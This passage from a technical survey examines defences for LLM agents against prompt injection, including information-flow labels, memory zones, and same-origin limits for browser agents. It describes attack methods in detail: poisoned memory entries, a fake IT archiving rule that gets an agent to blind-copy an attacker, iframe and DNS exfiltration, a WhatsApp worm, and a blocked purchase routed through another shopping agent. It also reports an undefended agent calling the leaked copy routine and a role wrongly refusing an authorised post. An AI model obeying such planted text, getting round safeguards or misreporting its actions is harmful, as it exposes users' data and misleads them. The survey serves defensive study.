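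CaMeL writes a whole program before it reads anything, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time and can react to trusted results. FIDES also labels the conversation between the model and its tools. When a tool returns something, FIDES checks whether adding it would make the conversation untrusted. If so, it stores only the untrusted fields in variables and shows the model the variables' names. For example, the model might see an email's date but not its subject or body.

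The main model can then pass the hidden field's variable to another tool unread, ask an isolated model a question about it, or open it. Opening it exposes the main model to the text and makes the conversation untrusted from then on.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows actions with serious consequences only if both the decision to act and the values passed to the tool are trusted. Another allows data to be sent only to people who are permitted to read it. Policies can also treat each value differently. For a messaging tool, a policy might require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allow the message to come from a web search.

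Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets, and let $g$ be the effect of one particular series of steps. Then

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means that an outsider who sees only the public data can't tell the two apart. Secrets can't flow directly into anything public. But the property compares runs that take the same steps, so it says nothing about what an outsider learns from which steps the agent took. If an agent reads a salary file and posts a public message only when someone's pay has risen, the existence of the message gives the answer away. CaMeL's if-statements can leak in the same way.

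A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out, but in practice it would bar an agent from any publicly visible action after it had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not cover information revealed by clues such as timing.

### What the AgentDojo results depend on

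Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening an untrusted variable and acting on its contents.

The benchmark recorded three successful attacks against the full system, which the team examined and discounted. Across all the agents tested, they discounted cases where the policy had blocked the action but the benchmark counted it anyway, where the policy permitted the action, or where the attack changed only text. Their reasons are sound for judging whether the policy held, but a user who receives an altered summary may still think the attack worked.

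I have more doubts about the labels. AgentDojo has none, so the FIDES team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This tests enforcement cleanly, but the labels covered every place the benchmark's attacks could appear. A company has to work out which fields outsiders can write, and FIDES offers no protection where the company gets this wrong.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

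| Tasks | Undefended agent | Labels and policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES averaged about 50%, 8 points better than an agent with labels but no hidden variables and 34 points worse than the undefended agent. Much of that 34-point loss came from GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names and often failed to use the isolated model when it should have. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model from 2024, the lead over the agent without hidden variables grew to 16 points, and travel completion rose from 41% to 68%. FIDES with o1 came within 6.3% of the undefended agent when the policies were off. Better models should narrow the gap further.

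Even a more capable model couldn't complete every task while respecting the policy, because some tasks require what the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design.

### Label creep

The middle column of the table shows the effect of label creep, in which labels fall as data mix until the system permits very little. Combining data can lower a label but never raise it, so an agent that keeps everything in one conversation becomes untrusted as soon as it reads one untrusted item, and stays that way. On the Slack tasks, this cut the completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0% with no attacker present.

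The problem is worst in long tasks. If one item in twenty is untrusted and the items are independent, the chance that an agent has read only trusted items after 50 is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The set of people allowed to read the agent's output shrinks in a similar way. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. After a few more documents, there may be nobody who is allowed to read the summary.

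The travel row is the exception, because many travel tools could run in an untrusted conversation as long as no private data leaked. Label creep does no harm when the remaining actions don't require a high label.

Hiding untrusted fields in variables slows label creep, and labelling each field separately keeps one untrusted field from making a whole email untrusted. The model can still lower the conversation's label unnecessarily. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but GPT-4o fetched the full list of channels and made its conversation untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the model about labels and policies so that it can plan around them. They also cite a method that finds which earlier messages a reply depended on, regenerates the reply from those alone, and gives it their label. This method is more permissive but requires extra model calls.

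### Raising a label again

Label creep pushes designers to raise labels, and each endorsement gives an attacker a chance to get something through. Costa and colleagues give the example of a system that marks a document as trusted after a commercial detector finds no injection in it. They warn that relying on detectors and model decisions can weaken the guarantee. The policy check is still deterministic, but the label it uses is only as reliable as the detector. Adaptive attacks can get past such detectors, as Ma and colleagues found with PIGuard. If the system marked a document containing such an attack as trusted, every later check would treat the document like the user's own words.

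FIDES has a narrower option that adds a data type to the label. A yes-or-no answer from an email stays untrusted, but its label also records that it can carry only one bit. A policy can then accept untrusted one-bit answers for a particular action. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model answers whether there is a request, and the main model sees only that answer. In response to a second question, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool.

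This keeps the sender's text away from the main model, but still lets the sender decide whether an event appears in the calendar and what it contains. An email asking for a meeting is enough, without any injection. That is acceptable for a calendar entry that the user can delete. The same exception for payments would recreate the approved-invoice problem.

The FIDES experiments didn't include this feature because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so they provide no evidence about it. Jacob and colleagues' case studies are better evidence that typed answers can be useful, although they don't test exceptions in a policy.

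Letting one action accept untrusted data is safer than relabeling the data as trusted. If a detector marks a document as trusted, every tool treats it as trusted, including tools added later. If the calendar is instead allowed to accept an untrusted "yes", the "yes" keeps its label, and the payment service can still refuse it.

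## Memory zones for content that persists

An integrity label protects a system only while it stays attached to the data. CaMeL and FIDES track where data came from during a task, but many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. An agent might read a web page on Monday, save a paraphrase of one of the page's claims, and find the note on Tuesday. By then the page is no longer in the agent's input, and the note looks like something the agent or its user already knew. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as single-session defences that assume the memory is clean.

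Summarising a claim can also change who seems to have made it. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow, and the agent's summary records this as the user's own habit. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the summaries, 93.3% of the paper's synthetic attacks later led to a high-risk action that nobody had authorised. A content filter cut this to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. The filter made no difference against attacks with more varied wording.

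An attacker can get text into an agent's memory without direct access to it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) list four ways this can happen in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The text may ask the agent to remember something, or the agent may have standing orders to save whatever seems useful. The agent may also summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The researchers tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw (the program the Cline attacker installed on users' machines), both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

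Attacks planted a false memory entry in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Those entries then influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves entries more freely and loads its memory into the model's context at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, retrieves entries only when the model decides to search.

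Other models store false entries more readily. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.5 to save false memories about the user in up to 99.8% of cases. Detectors are less effective against false memories than against ordinary injections, because a false memory need not contain an instruction. The best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

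A harmless note stored in memory can still change how an agent behaves. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenClaw agent's memory a writing convention that called for a short review of risks in each document. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for one, and never did so without the note. A contrary instruction from the user stopped the behaviour completely, but users can give one only if they know about the behaviour.

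### The audit of OpenClaw's source code

OpenClaw is a local agent, meaning it runs on the user's machine. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li et al., June 2026) describes OpenClaw and the similar programs Nanobot and PicoClaw as running with the full privileges of whoever starts them. To turn a request into an action, several pieces of code build the prompt, interpret the model's reply, choose tools, write to memory and check permissions, all with the same privileges. A fault in the memory writer can therefore expose the user's files and passwords. OpenSSH had the same weakness before it split its processes.

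The audit covered only OpenClaw. Its maintainers had published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues recovered usable vulnerable code for 446 of them. Twelve were critical and 134 were high severity. The largest group, 77 advisories, involved bypassing an authorisation check. Another 31 involved file paths that led outside a permitted folder, and 30 involved input that could run as a command.

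These are ordinary programming faults, and general-purpose scanners missed most of them. Zhang and colleagues wrote extra rules for the scanners Semgrep and CodeQL, then tested them on 217 advisories published after the rules were finished. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

The scoring was generous because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the maintainers later changed to fix the fault. On OpenClaw's current code, the two scanners with the new rules each produced about 3,500 to 3,800 warnings. A reviewer checked 25 warnings from each scanner, and only 3 of each 25 were correct. With so many false alarms, some of the credited detections may have been luck. The advisories are better evidence than the detection rates because they document real faults in code that runs with all of the user's privileges.

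### ZoneClaw's zones and roles

ZoneClaw adds separation to an OpenClaw agent without changing OpenClaw's code. It borrows integrity levels from Biba and certified upgrades from Clark and Wilson, and divides the agent's memory files into three zones:

- The policy zone contains rules that the user wrote about what each zone means and what each role may do. No part of the agent can edit it.
- The trusted zone contains facts, contacts and procedures that the user confirmed, or that the agent checked against approved tools or official sources.
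- The untrusted zone contains claims from emails, chats and web pages, each with its source. The agent can keep them for reference but may not act on them.

Four roles share the work. Each is a separate model process with its own instructions and tools.

| Role | Job | Reads at startup | May write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Divides the user's request into tasks | Policy and trusted zones | Nothing |
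| Observer | Reads outside content and records claims | Untrusted zone, and notes about tools from the trusted zone | Untrusted zone |
| Gatekeeper | Decides which claims to promote | All three zones | Trusted zone |
| Executor | Carries out tasks, such as sending messages | Policy and trusted zones | Nothing |

The Observer resembles a quarantined model, except that it leaves notes for later sessions. It can't see the policy, so it can't tailor its notes to pass the Gatekeeper's check. The Gatekeeper compares a claim with the policy and the existing trusted facts, and writes it into the trusted zone if they support it. Otherwise the claim stays where it is, and the Planner and Executor never load it. This separation also avoids label creep, since the agent can collect any number of untrusted claims without lowering the trust level of the memory it acts on.

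### A travel code and a false archiving rule

Ma and colleagues published the records of a trial that shows both outcomes. A user asks the agent to read the unread mail and update its memory. One email contains a genuine code for booking travel. Another looks like a notice from the IT department and claims that the company now archives all outgoing mail. It says that anyone using a command-line mail program has to copy each message by hand to the archive address, which belongs to the attacker.

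The Observer saves both claims in the untrusted zone with their sources. It notes beside the archiving rule that someone should verify it before changing how the agent sends mail. The Gatekeeper promotes the travel code but leaves the archiving rule in the untrusted zone because the rule would change the agent's actions.

In a new session, the user asks the agent to email a colleague, Sarah, an update that includes the travel code. The Planner finds the code in the trusted zone but nothing there about archiving, so the Executor sends the message only to Sarah.

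An undefended OpenClaw agent put both claims in the same memory file, then sent Sarah the correct update and blind-copied the attacker. Its report to the user listed the extra address as a routine compliance copy. A defence called Watcher, in which a second model reviews every change to memory, also failed in the trial that Ma and colleagues recorded. The reviewing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, approved the rule as a legitimate compliance requirement.

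### Attack success and completed tasks

The extra email copy was one of four attacks. In another, a chat message caused the agent to repeat its status updates in a channel the attacker could read. The other two led the agent to use a fake documentation site or a fake shop. In every trial, the agent encountered the false claim during one task, then did the user's next task in a fresh session that kept only the memory files.

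The other defences in the comparison were:

- PrivSep, in which one agent reads outside content and passes a structured summary to another that acts
- ClawGuard, which checks each tool call against limits it derives from the task
- MELON, which predicts what the agent would do without the user's request, and blocks calls that match the prediction

The table shows how many of the 30 trials of each attack succeeded against agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column counts completed tasks in the 60 email and chat trials, where an agent could do what the user wanted and still serve the attacker.

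| Defence | Email copy | Chat copy | Fake documentation | Fake shop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 28 | 30 | 18 | 59 |
| Watcher | 8 | 26 | 22 | 26 | 56 |
| PrivSep | 1 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 52 |
| ClawGuard | 0 | 28 | 29 | 15 | 50 |
| MELON | 18 | 27 | 29 | 23 | 59 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

ClawGuard stopped every email copy but hardly any chat copies. An unknown outside address looks suspicious by itself, whereas the attacker's chat channel had a plausible internal name. The comparison probably understates what the rival defences can do, because ZoneClaw's designers adapted them to persistent memory themselves and replaced part of MELON's method.

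Across Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 to 6. The agents completed the user's task in 458 trials. All six successful attacks used the fake documentation site against Qwen3.7-Plus, so the protection still depends somewhat on the model.

ZoneClaw achieved this while still storing the attacker's claims. With Sonnet 4.6, the claim remained in the untrusted zone in 119 of 120 trials, and the Gatekeeper never promoted it. When the Gatekeeper was removed and every claim was copied into the trusted zone, the Executor treated the claims as already checked, and 34 of 60 attacks succeeded.

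Ma and colleagues also tested the design against attackers who knew it. One included fake evidence of approval in the same email as the false rule, and another split the rule between two emails. Neither succeeded in 15 trials. By the team's own method, no successes in 15 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 20%. Also, unlike the adaptive attacker in AutoDojo, these attackers did not revise their emails after each failure.

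The separation made the agent slower. An email task with Qwen3.7-Plus took 177 seconds instead of 78, mainly because the roles wait for one another. It also cost 1.74 times as much. On 30 office tasks with no attacker, the average score fell from 50.6% to 47.0%. That drop could be due to chance, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of ten points.

Some failures came from dividing roles between the Planner and the Executor. In one trial, the user told the agent to post an update without waiting for approval. The Planner interpreted this correctly, but the Executor had access only to a stored rule requiring confirmation, so it refused to post. Ma and colleagues suggest passing an authorisation token, much like a signed approval, from the Planner to the Executor.

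### Rules that the operating system does not enforce

ZoneClaw separates the roles by giving each one different files and a different list of tools. Plugins in OpenClaw also stop the Planner from reading the untrusted notes and the Observer from writing anywhere except those notes. These controls all run inside the agent's own software. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype tests how the agent behaves under these rules, not whether an operating system would enforce the boundary if the software were attacked.

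If a file tool has one of the path faults that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, an attacker might use it to write a claim directly to the trusted zone, bypassing the Gatekeeper. A sturdier version could run each role under its own user account and let only the Gatekeeper's account write trusted files. OpenSSH separates its processes this way, and a tool such as Sandlock could impose similar limits on folders.

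### A gatekeeper that reads the claim

File permissions would not help if the Gatekeeper made a bad decision. Because the Gatekeeper is a language model, a claim can influence whether the Gatekeeper promotes it, so the Gatekeeper falls short of Clark and Wilson's standard for a gate.

The travel code points to a more specific weakness, because nothing supported it except the email it came in. Ma and colleagues ran 30 trials with only harmless facts in the inbox, and the Gatekeeper promoted all three facts every time. In another 30 trials with only the false archiving rule, it never promoted the rule. They conclude that the Gatekeeper judges a claim by what it would have the agent do.

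That is a sensible way to sort claims, but their stated rule instead requires support from the policy or from trusted facts. A false travel code would probably have passed as easily as the real one, and none of their attacks used a plain false fact like this. In an accounts pipeline, a supplier's new bank account is also a plain fact, and accepting a false one can mean losing the whole payment.

Xu and colleagues replace the model's judgment with ordinary code. In their system, PPMF, the platform records where each memory came from and keeps that record outside the text, where the model can't change it. A memory can have no more authority than the weakest observation behind it. This extends the invoice model's minimum rule to later sessions.

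Before a tool call, the code compares the authority of the relevant memories with the risk of the action. Read-only actions can rely on claims from outside sources, but sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires confirmation the user gave through the interface. The code also matches memories to the account or recipient in the request, so a confirmed note about one supplier can't be used to authorise a payment to another.

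No unauthorised high-risk action passed this gate in their tests, as long as the recorded origins, confirmations and risk levels were correct. This result follows largely from the rule, since the attacks had no recorded confirmation. The rule doesn't distinguish true unconfirmed claims from false ones, so the user must confirm even true claims before the agent can take high-risk actions based on them. This brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

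### Sources that share an origin

A gate could require a second source instead of the user's approval. Louck proposes a system that lets an agent act on an outside claim only if two independent trusted sources support it, or if the user authorises that exact action. Copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources.

The software can count sources, but someone has to establish that they are independent. Suppose a company's accounts system and its purchasing system each have the wrong bank account for one supplier in a hundred. If the errors are unrelated, both systems will be wrong about only one supplier in ten thousand. If both import their data from a website where suppliers edit their own details, both will be wrong about the same one in a hundred, so checking the second system adds nothing. A criminal who takes over a supplier's login can also change both records at once.

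An agent's own notes can create the same illusion. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a memory-auditing method that doesn't count an earlier note as independent evidence for a new claim from the same history. ZoneClaw's Gatekeeper would benefit from a similar rule, because everything it promotes can be used to support later claims.

An attacker could exploit this over several days. Monday's email might say that a certain person now handles supplier accounts, which sounds harmless enough to promote. On Friday, that person sends new payment details, and the Gatekeeper finds support for the sender in the trusted zone, though both messages came from the same stranger. Ma and colleagues repeated a false rule over ten daily sessions, and the Gatekeeper did not promote it in any of three runs. But they did not first build up facts to support the rule.

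### Trusted facts that go out of date

A correct decision can also become wrong later. ZoneClaw specifies how a claim enters the trusted zone but not when it should leave. If a supplier really changes banks, the new account conflicts with the trusted one. A Gatekeeper that relies on existing facts will tend to keep the old account, and the payment will go to the wrong account even though no attacker is involved. An attacker may also acquire the domain name of a documentation site that the user approved years ago, and the agent will then follow a trusted link to the attacker's page.

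*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing every memory with its source, time and history of changes. A gate can then use that record to find the facts that depended on a source that is no longer trusted. Xu and colleagues allow a user's confirmation to have an expiry date, although their experiments didn't use one.

Short expiry dates mean more requests for confirmation, so it makes sense to set them by how much harm a mistake would do. A preference for brief emails can stay in memory for years. For a bank account, the agent could store only where to find the details, then check the company's register before each payment.

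## Browser agents that carry the user's identity across sites

An agent in a web browser can use any account its user is logged in to, whereas the agents in earlier sections use credentials that someone chose to give them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with such an agent built in, and Google has added one to Chrome. Users ask these agents to summarise pages, fill in forms or shop.

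### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long treated each website as a separate trust zone. A page's origin consists of the scheme (usually http or https), host name and port number in its address. The same-origin policy stops a script on a page from one origin from reading data from another. If a user has a bank's site and a malicious site open at the same time, the malicious site's scripts can't read the user's balance. According to web.dev's *same origin policy*, one compromised script could expose everything in the browser without this rule.

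The same-origin policy restricts what a page can read from other origins more than what it can send to them. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a page may send another origin requests that fetch a page or submit a form. If the browser attaches the user's cookies, the small pieces of data that prove a login, the other site may treat the request as the user's own. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page exploits this to change a setting or make a payment, even though it can't read the reply. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a trusted site's page, where it runs with that site's origin and can read the site's data.

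The policy doesn't apply to people. Users can copy their bank balance into an email, because the browser is designed on the assumption that they know what they are doing.

### An agent as a channel between sites

A browser agent moves data between sites as a person does, but it may follow instructions in the pages it reads. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how a malicious page can exploit this. The page displays another site's page in an iframe. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both pages. It then follows an instruction hidden in the outer page and enters the summary into a form, which submits itself to the attacker. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read data across origins.

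Many sensitive sites can't be loaded in other sites' frames, or don't keep the user logged in there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are more worried about a malicious advert in a frame using the agent to steal content from the page around it than about a malicious page stealing content from a site it frames.

A browser agent can carry information from one page to another even if the two are never open together, because it keeps a history of what it has read. It might process a pharmacy order in the morning and copy the details into a forum comment in the afternoon. The user's logins are also ambient authority, meaning they apply to the agent's requests automatically, so a bank would accept a request that the agent made because of text a stranger wrote.

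### Trail of Bits' four violations

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. The company's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides such a browser into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the sites the user visits (each its own zone), and the wider internet, including attackers' pages. Data can cross between these zones in four unwanted ways.

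| Violation | Where the data goes | Example | Older web vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the chat | A document makes the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon | Reflected XSS, in which a malicious link makes a site run the attacker's script |
| CTX_IN (context in) | From a user's site into the chat, and on to the model's provider | The agent reads a name from a page that requires the user's login | CSRF, when an attacker's page causes the read and the agent leaks the result |
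| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | From the chat into a user's site or browsing history | The agent logs the user in to an account that the attacker controls | Login CSRF, which has the same effect |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | From the chat to the internet | The agent opens a web address that contains the user's name | Reflected XSS that sends stolen data to the attacker |

Trail of Bits compares complete attacks, most of which combine several violations, with older attacks. It draws no comparison for REV_CTX_IN, but login CSRF is a close match. CTX_IN by itself is often part of the agent's job, since a user who asks about an order wants the agent to read the order page. It becomes dangerous when a stranger's text can cause the read and the agent can also send data out.

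It is difficult to stop a browser agent from leaking data. Trail of Bits leaked data through DNS lookups of invented subdomains even when a browser let the agent contact only approved domains. It also hid data in web searches whose terms a site owner can monitor.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree on when to publish a flaw. It also gives no success rates, so its attacks show what can go wrong but don't help readers choose a browser.

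### Tests of named browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven named products in January and February 2026, using their own websites.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Declined the report |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Acknowledged it |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No reply |
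| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No reply |
| Brave Leo | No | No | Acknowledged it |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | Acknowledged it |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No reply |

They stole data through Atlas in both directions between the frame and the outer page. The next three agents in the table had the same access but refused to follow the instructions on the test page. The refusals came from the models' training, so a more skilful injection might still have worked. Claude for Chrome was the most powerful because it could run its own scripts in any page. It could also read passwords displayed as dots.

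OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly fair, since the basic test used a prompt telling the agent to do what the page instructed. But the study examined what an attacker could reach after a successful injection, and better injections for these browsers already exist.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data between sites. In each run, the agent handled private information on one page, then did an ordinary task on a second page that contained an injection. Most of the pages were imitations of real sites. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page.

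Atlas, which used GPT-5.5, committed violations in 99 of 150 runs, and in 29 of 30 when the second page was an imitation of Google Forms. Someone had to carry out the Atlas runs by hand, which allowed only three per pair of sites, so its results for individual pairs mean little. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, leaked data in between 3% and 100% of runs with GPT-5.4, depending on the two sites.

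BrowserOS never leaked data when it visited two pages in turn and neither contained an injection. When the first page was in a frame inside the second, BrowserOS leaked data every time, even with no attacker. The user had asked it to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, and it included the frame's contents. Some users would want that, which makes it hard to write a rule that blocks only unwanted transfers.

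### Separate profiles and limits on origins

The simplest fix is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser profile with none of the user's cookies or history. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure. A page can still mislead the agent or extract what the user typed in the chat, but the agent can no longer read or change the user's accounts. It also can't check an order or answer a message unless the user logs in again inside the agent's profile, which removes much of the convenience of a browser agent. A narrower tool for each service, such as one for Gmail, keeps some access, but developers would need dozens of them.

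For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The browser lists every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site. If it has one origin, the agent may contact only that one, and if it has two or more, the agent may contact none. This rule would block most leaks to other sites, but an agent that had read a price at one shop couldn't open another shop to compare it.

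Wang and colleagues built a more permissive version, SOPGuard, for BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin. If the agent derives a text $x$ from earlier pieces of data $d_1, \dots, d_n$, then

$$O(x) = O(d_1) \cup \dots \cup O(d_n)$$

where $O$ is the set of origins. Before the agent types $x$ into a page, SOPGuard checks whether $O(x)$ contains any origin other than that page's own. If so, it pauses and asks the user.

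It is hard to decide which earlier data went into $x$. Counting everything the agent had read would cause label creep, with a question about almost every form once the agent had visited a second site. SOPGuard instead has the agent's own model identify the data it used. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for how well their predicted origins matched those chosen by human annotators, with two to ten origins. But the model reads the attacker's text while making this decision, as ZoneClaw's Gatekeeper does, so the text might cause it to leave out an origin.

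SOPGuard reduced violations to zero in the benchmark, slowed tasks by 2% to 6% and caused no measurable drop in completed tasks. Approved transfers don't count as violations, so the result shows only that the browser requested approval when it should have. Users could still answer wrongly, and approval fatigue makes that more likely when requests are frequent.

Detectors that look for injections in pages did less well. Wang and colleagues found that one, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of pages with injections but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones. Another, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of pages with injections.

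### Chrome's critic and origin sets

Google published its design for agents in Chrome in December 2025 (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The planning model reads web pages, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, so Google surrounds it with components that don't read those pages.

The User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that reviews each action the planner proposes. It receives the user's goal and metadata about the action, but no unfiltered page content. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the planner tries again or returns control to the user. This partly reverses CaMeL's design, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

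Parker claims only that a web page can't poison the critic "directly". The planner has read the page, so its proposals may carry some of the page's influence. The critic also has little context, so it might reject a sensible step whose purpose is clear only from the page, or approve the purchase of a T-shirt that the planner chose because of a fake review.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A gating function sorts the origins relevant to a task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. The agent can't see frames from any other origin. In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping basket on another. Chrome can allow this by making the recipe site read-only and the grocer writable, whereas Trail of Bits' rule would stop the agent from opening the grocer's site.

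New sites need approval from the gating function, which doesn't read web pages either. A fixed check lets the model write only known, public addresses, which should stop the agent from hiding private data in an invented one. The agent can still copy anything from a readable site to a writable one, so these limits contain a leak only if no attacker can read what appears on the writable site.

The version Google first shipped tracked only the writable set. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, weeks later, that Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites. They also question how Chrome decides that a site is relevant and how robust that decision is to malicious input.

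Finally, the user has to confirm some steps. Chrome asks before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model has no access to the password itself. For purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise because it depends partly on a model recognising that confirmation is needed. Each confirmation also interrupts a task the user wanted to hand over.

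*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) reports that Chrome's auto browse feature uses the critic and the origin limits, and stops for approval before it finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email. The browsing history now marks background pages that the agent opened, so users can tell them from their own visits. Google also offers companies rules that stop both employees and agents from moving sensitive data. Berschadski gives no figures for how many attacks any of these measures stop.

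### Attacks shown in August 2026

The security company Zenity presented attacks on Atlas at the Black Hat conference in August. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter through a link. The page contained hidden instructions, and the agent opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and messaged every contact. The message invited recipients to sign up too, so the attack could spread. An origin limit like Chrome's aims to prevent this, because WhatsApp is unrelated to a newsletter form.

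In another test, Atlas put a tablet in a user's Amazon basket, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked the purchase. Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to buy it, and Rufus did. The safeguards covered the purchase button but not messages to another agent that could make purchases. Google's ADK repository had the same weakness, since a comment from one agent could start a more privileged agent.

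Zenity found more than 20 problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and rated Atlas the best protected of those it tested. It had reported its findings to OpenAI in January. OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas, so the attacks may no longer work as shown.

### Pages with more than one author

All these limits treat a site as one zone, but a single page can contain text by many people. Suppose a furniture seller asks an agent to deal with a complaint on an online marketplace. The page shows the marketplace's order status, the customer's message and other buyers' reviews. The browser treats all three as having the same origin, but the marketplace wrote only the order status.

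Trail of Bits exploited such a mixture by sending a direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent followed the instructions in the message and collected the names of contacts. Trail of Bits compares this to persistent XSS, in which a site stores an attacker's script and serves it to other visitors. The agent could have sent the names back through Instagram's own chat, which an origin check would not have flagged.

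WebMCP lets websites describe functions that an agent can call instead of clicking through pages, but this cleaner interface doesn't remove the problem. In guidance reported in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Google warns that even a trusted site's functions can return malicious instructions if the results include comments or reviews.

A website usually has a record of who wrote each part of a page, but the browser doesn't. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a browser-level sandbox that limits the agent's ambient authority. The sandbox enforces policies that websites supply, so it depends on developers to write them correctly. *Prismata* (2026) describes a system that works without the cooperation of websites. It uses the page's structure to infer and label who controls each part, hides or restricts what strangers may have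 written, and limits the agent to actions that suit the task. That structure is mixed with the attacker's content, so the system has rules to limit how far a wrong label can spread.

The accounts pipeline avoids this difficulty because its designers know in advance which fields an invoice has. A browser agent may have to work on a site its designers have never seen. CaMeL plans before it reads, but a browser agent can't easily do that because it has to read the page to find out which buttons exist.

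*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes covering the parts that strangers wrote and letting the agent plan from the rest. If the agent needs information from a covered part, it queries a quarantined model, which can answer only in restricted types like those in Jacob and colleagues' agents. For the furniture seller, the quarantined model could report that the complaint concerns a late delivery, and the agent could then look up the order without reading the customer's words.

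The agent may need more than a category to write a good reply, though, especially if the customer has described an unusual fault. It then has to read a stranger's message and write an answer on the same site, and an attacker needs nothing more than that. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* suggests letting the browser reveal the text but restrict what the agent can do next, for example by stopping it from leaving the page. The agent then could not take the seller's data to another site, but it could still put that data in its reply to the customer.
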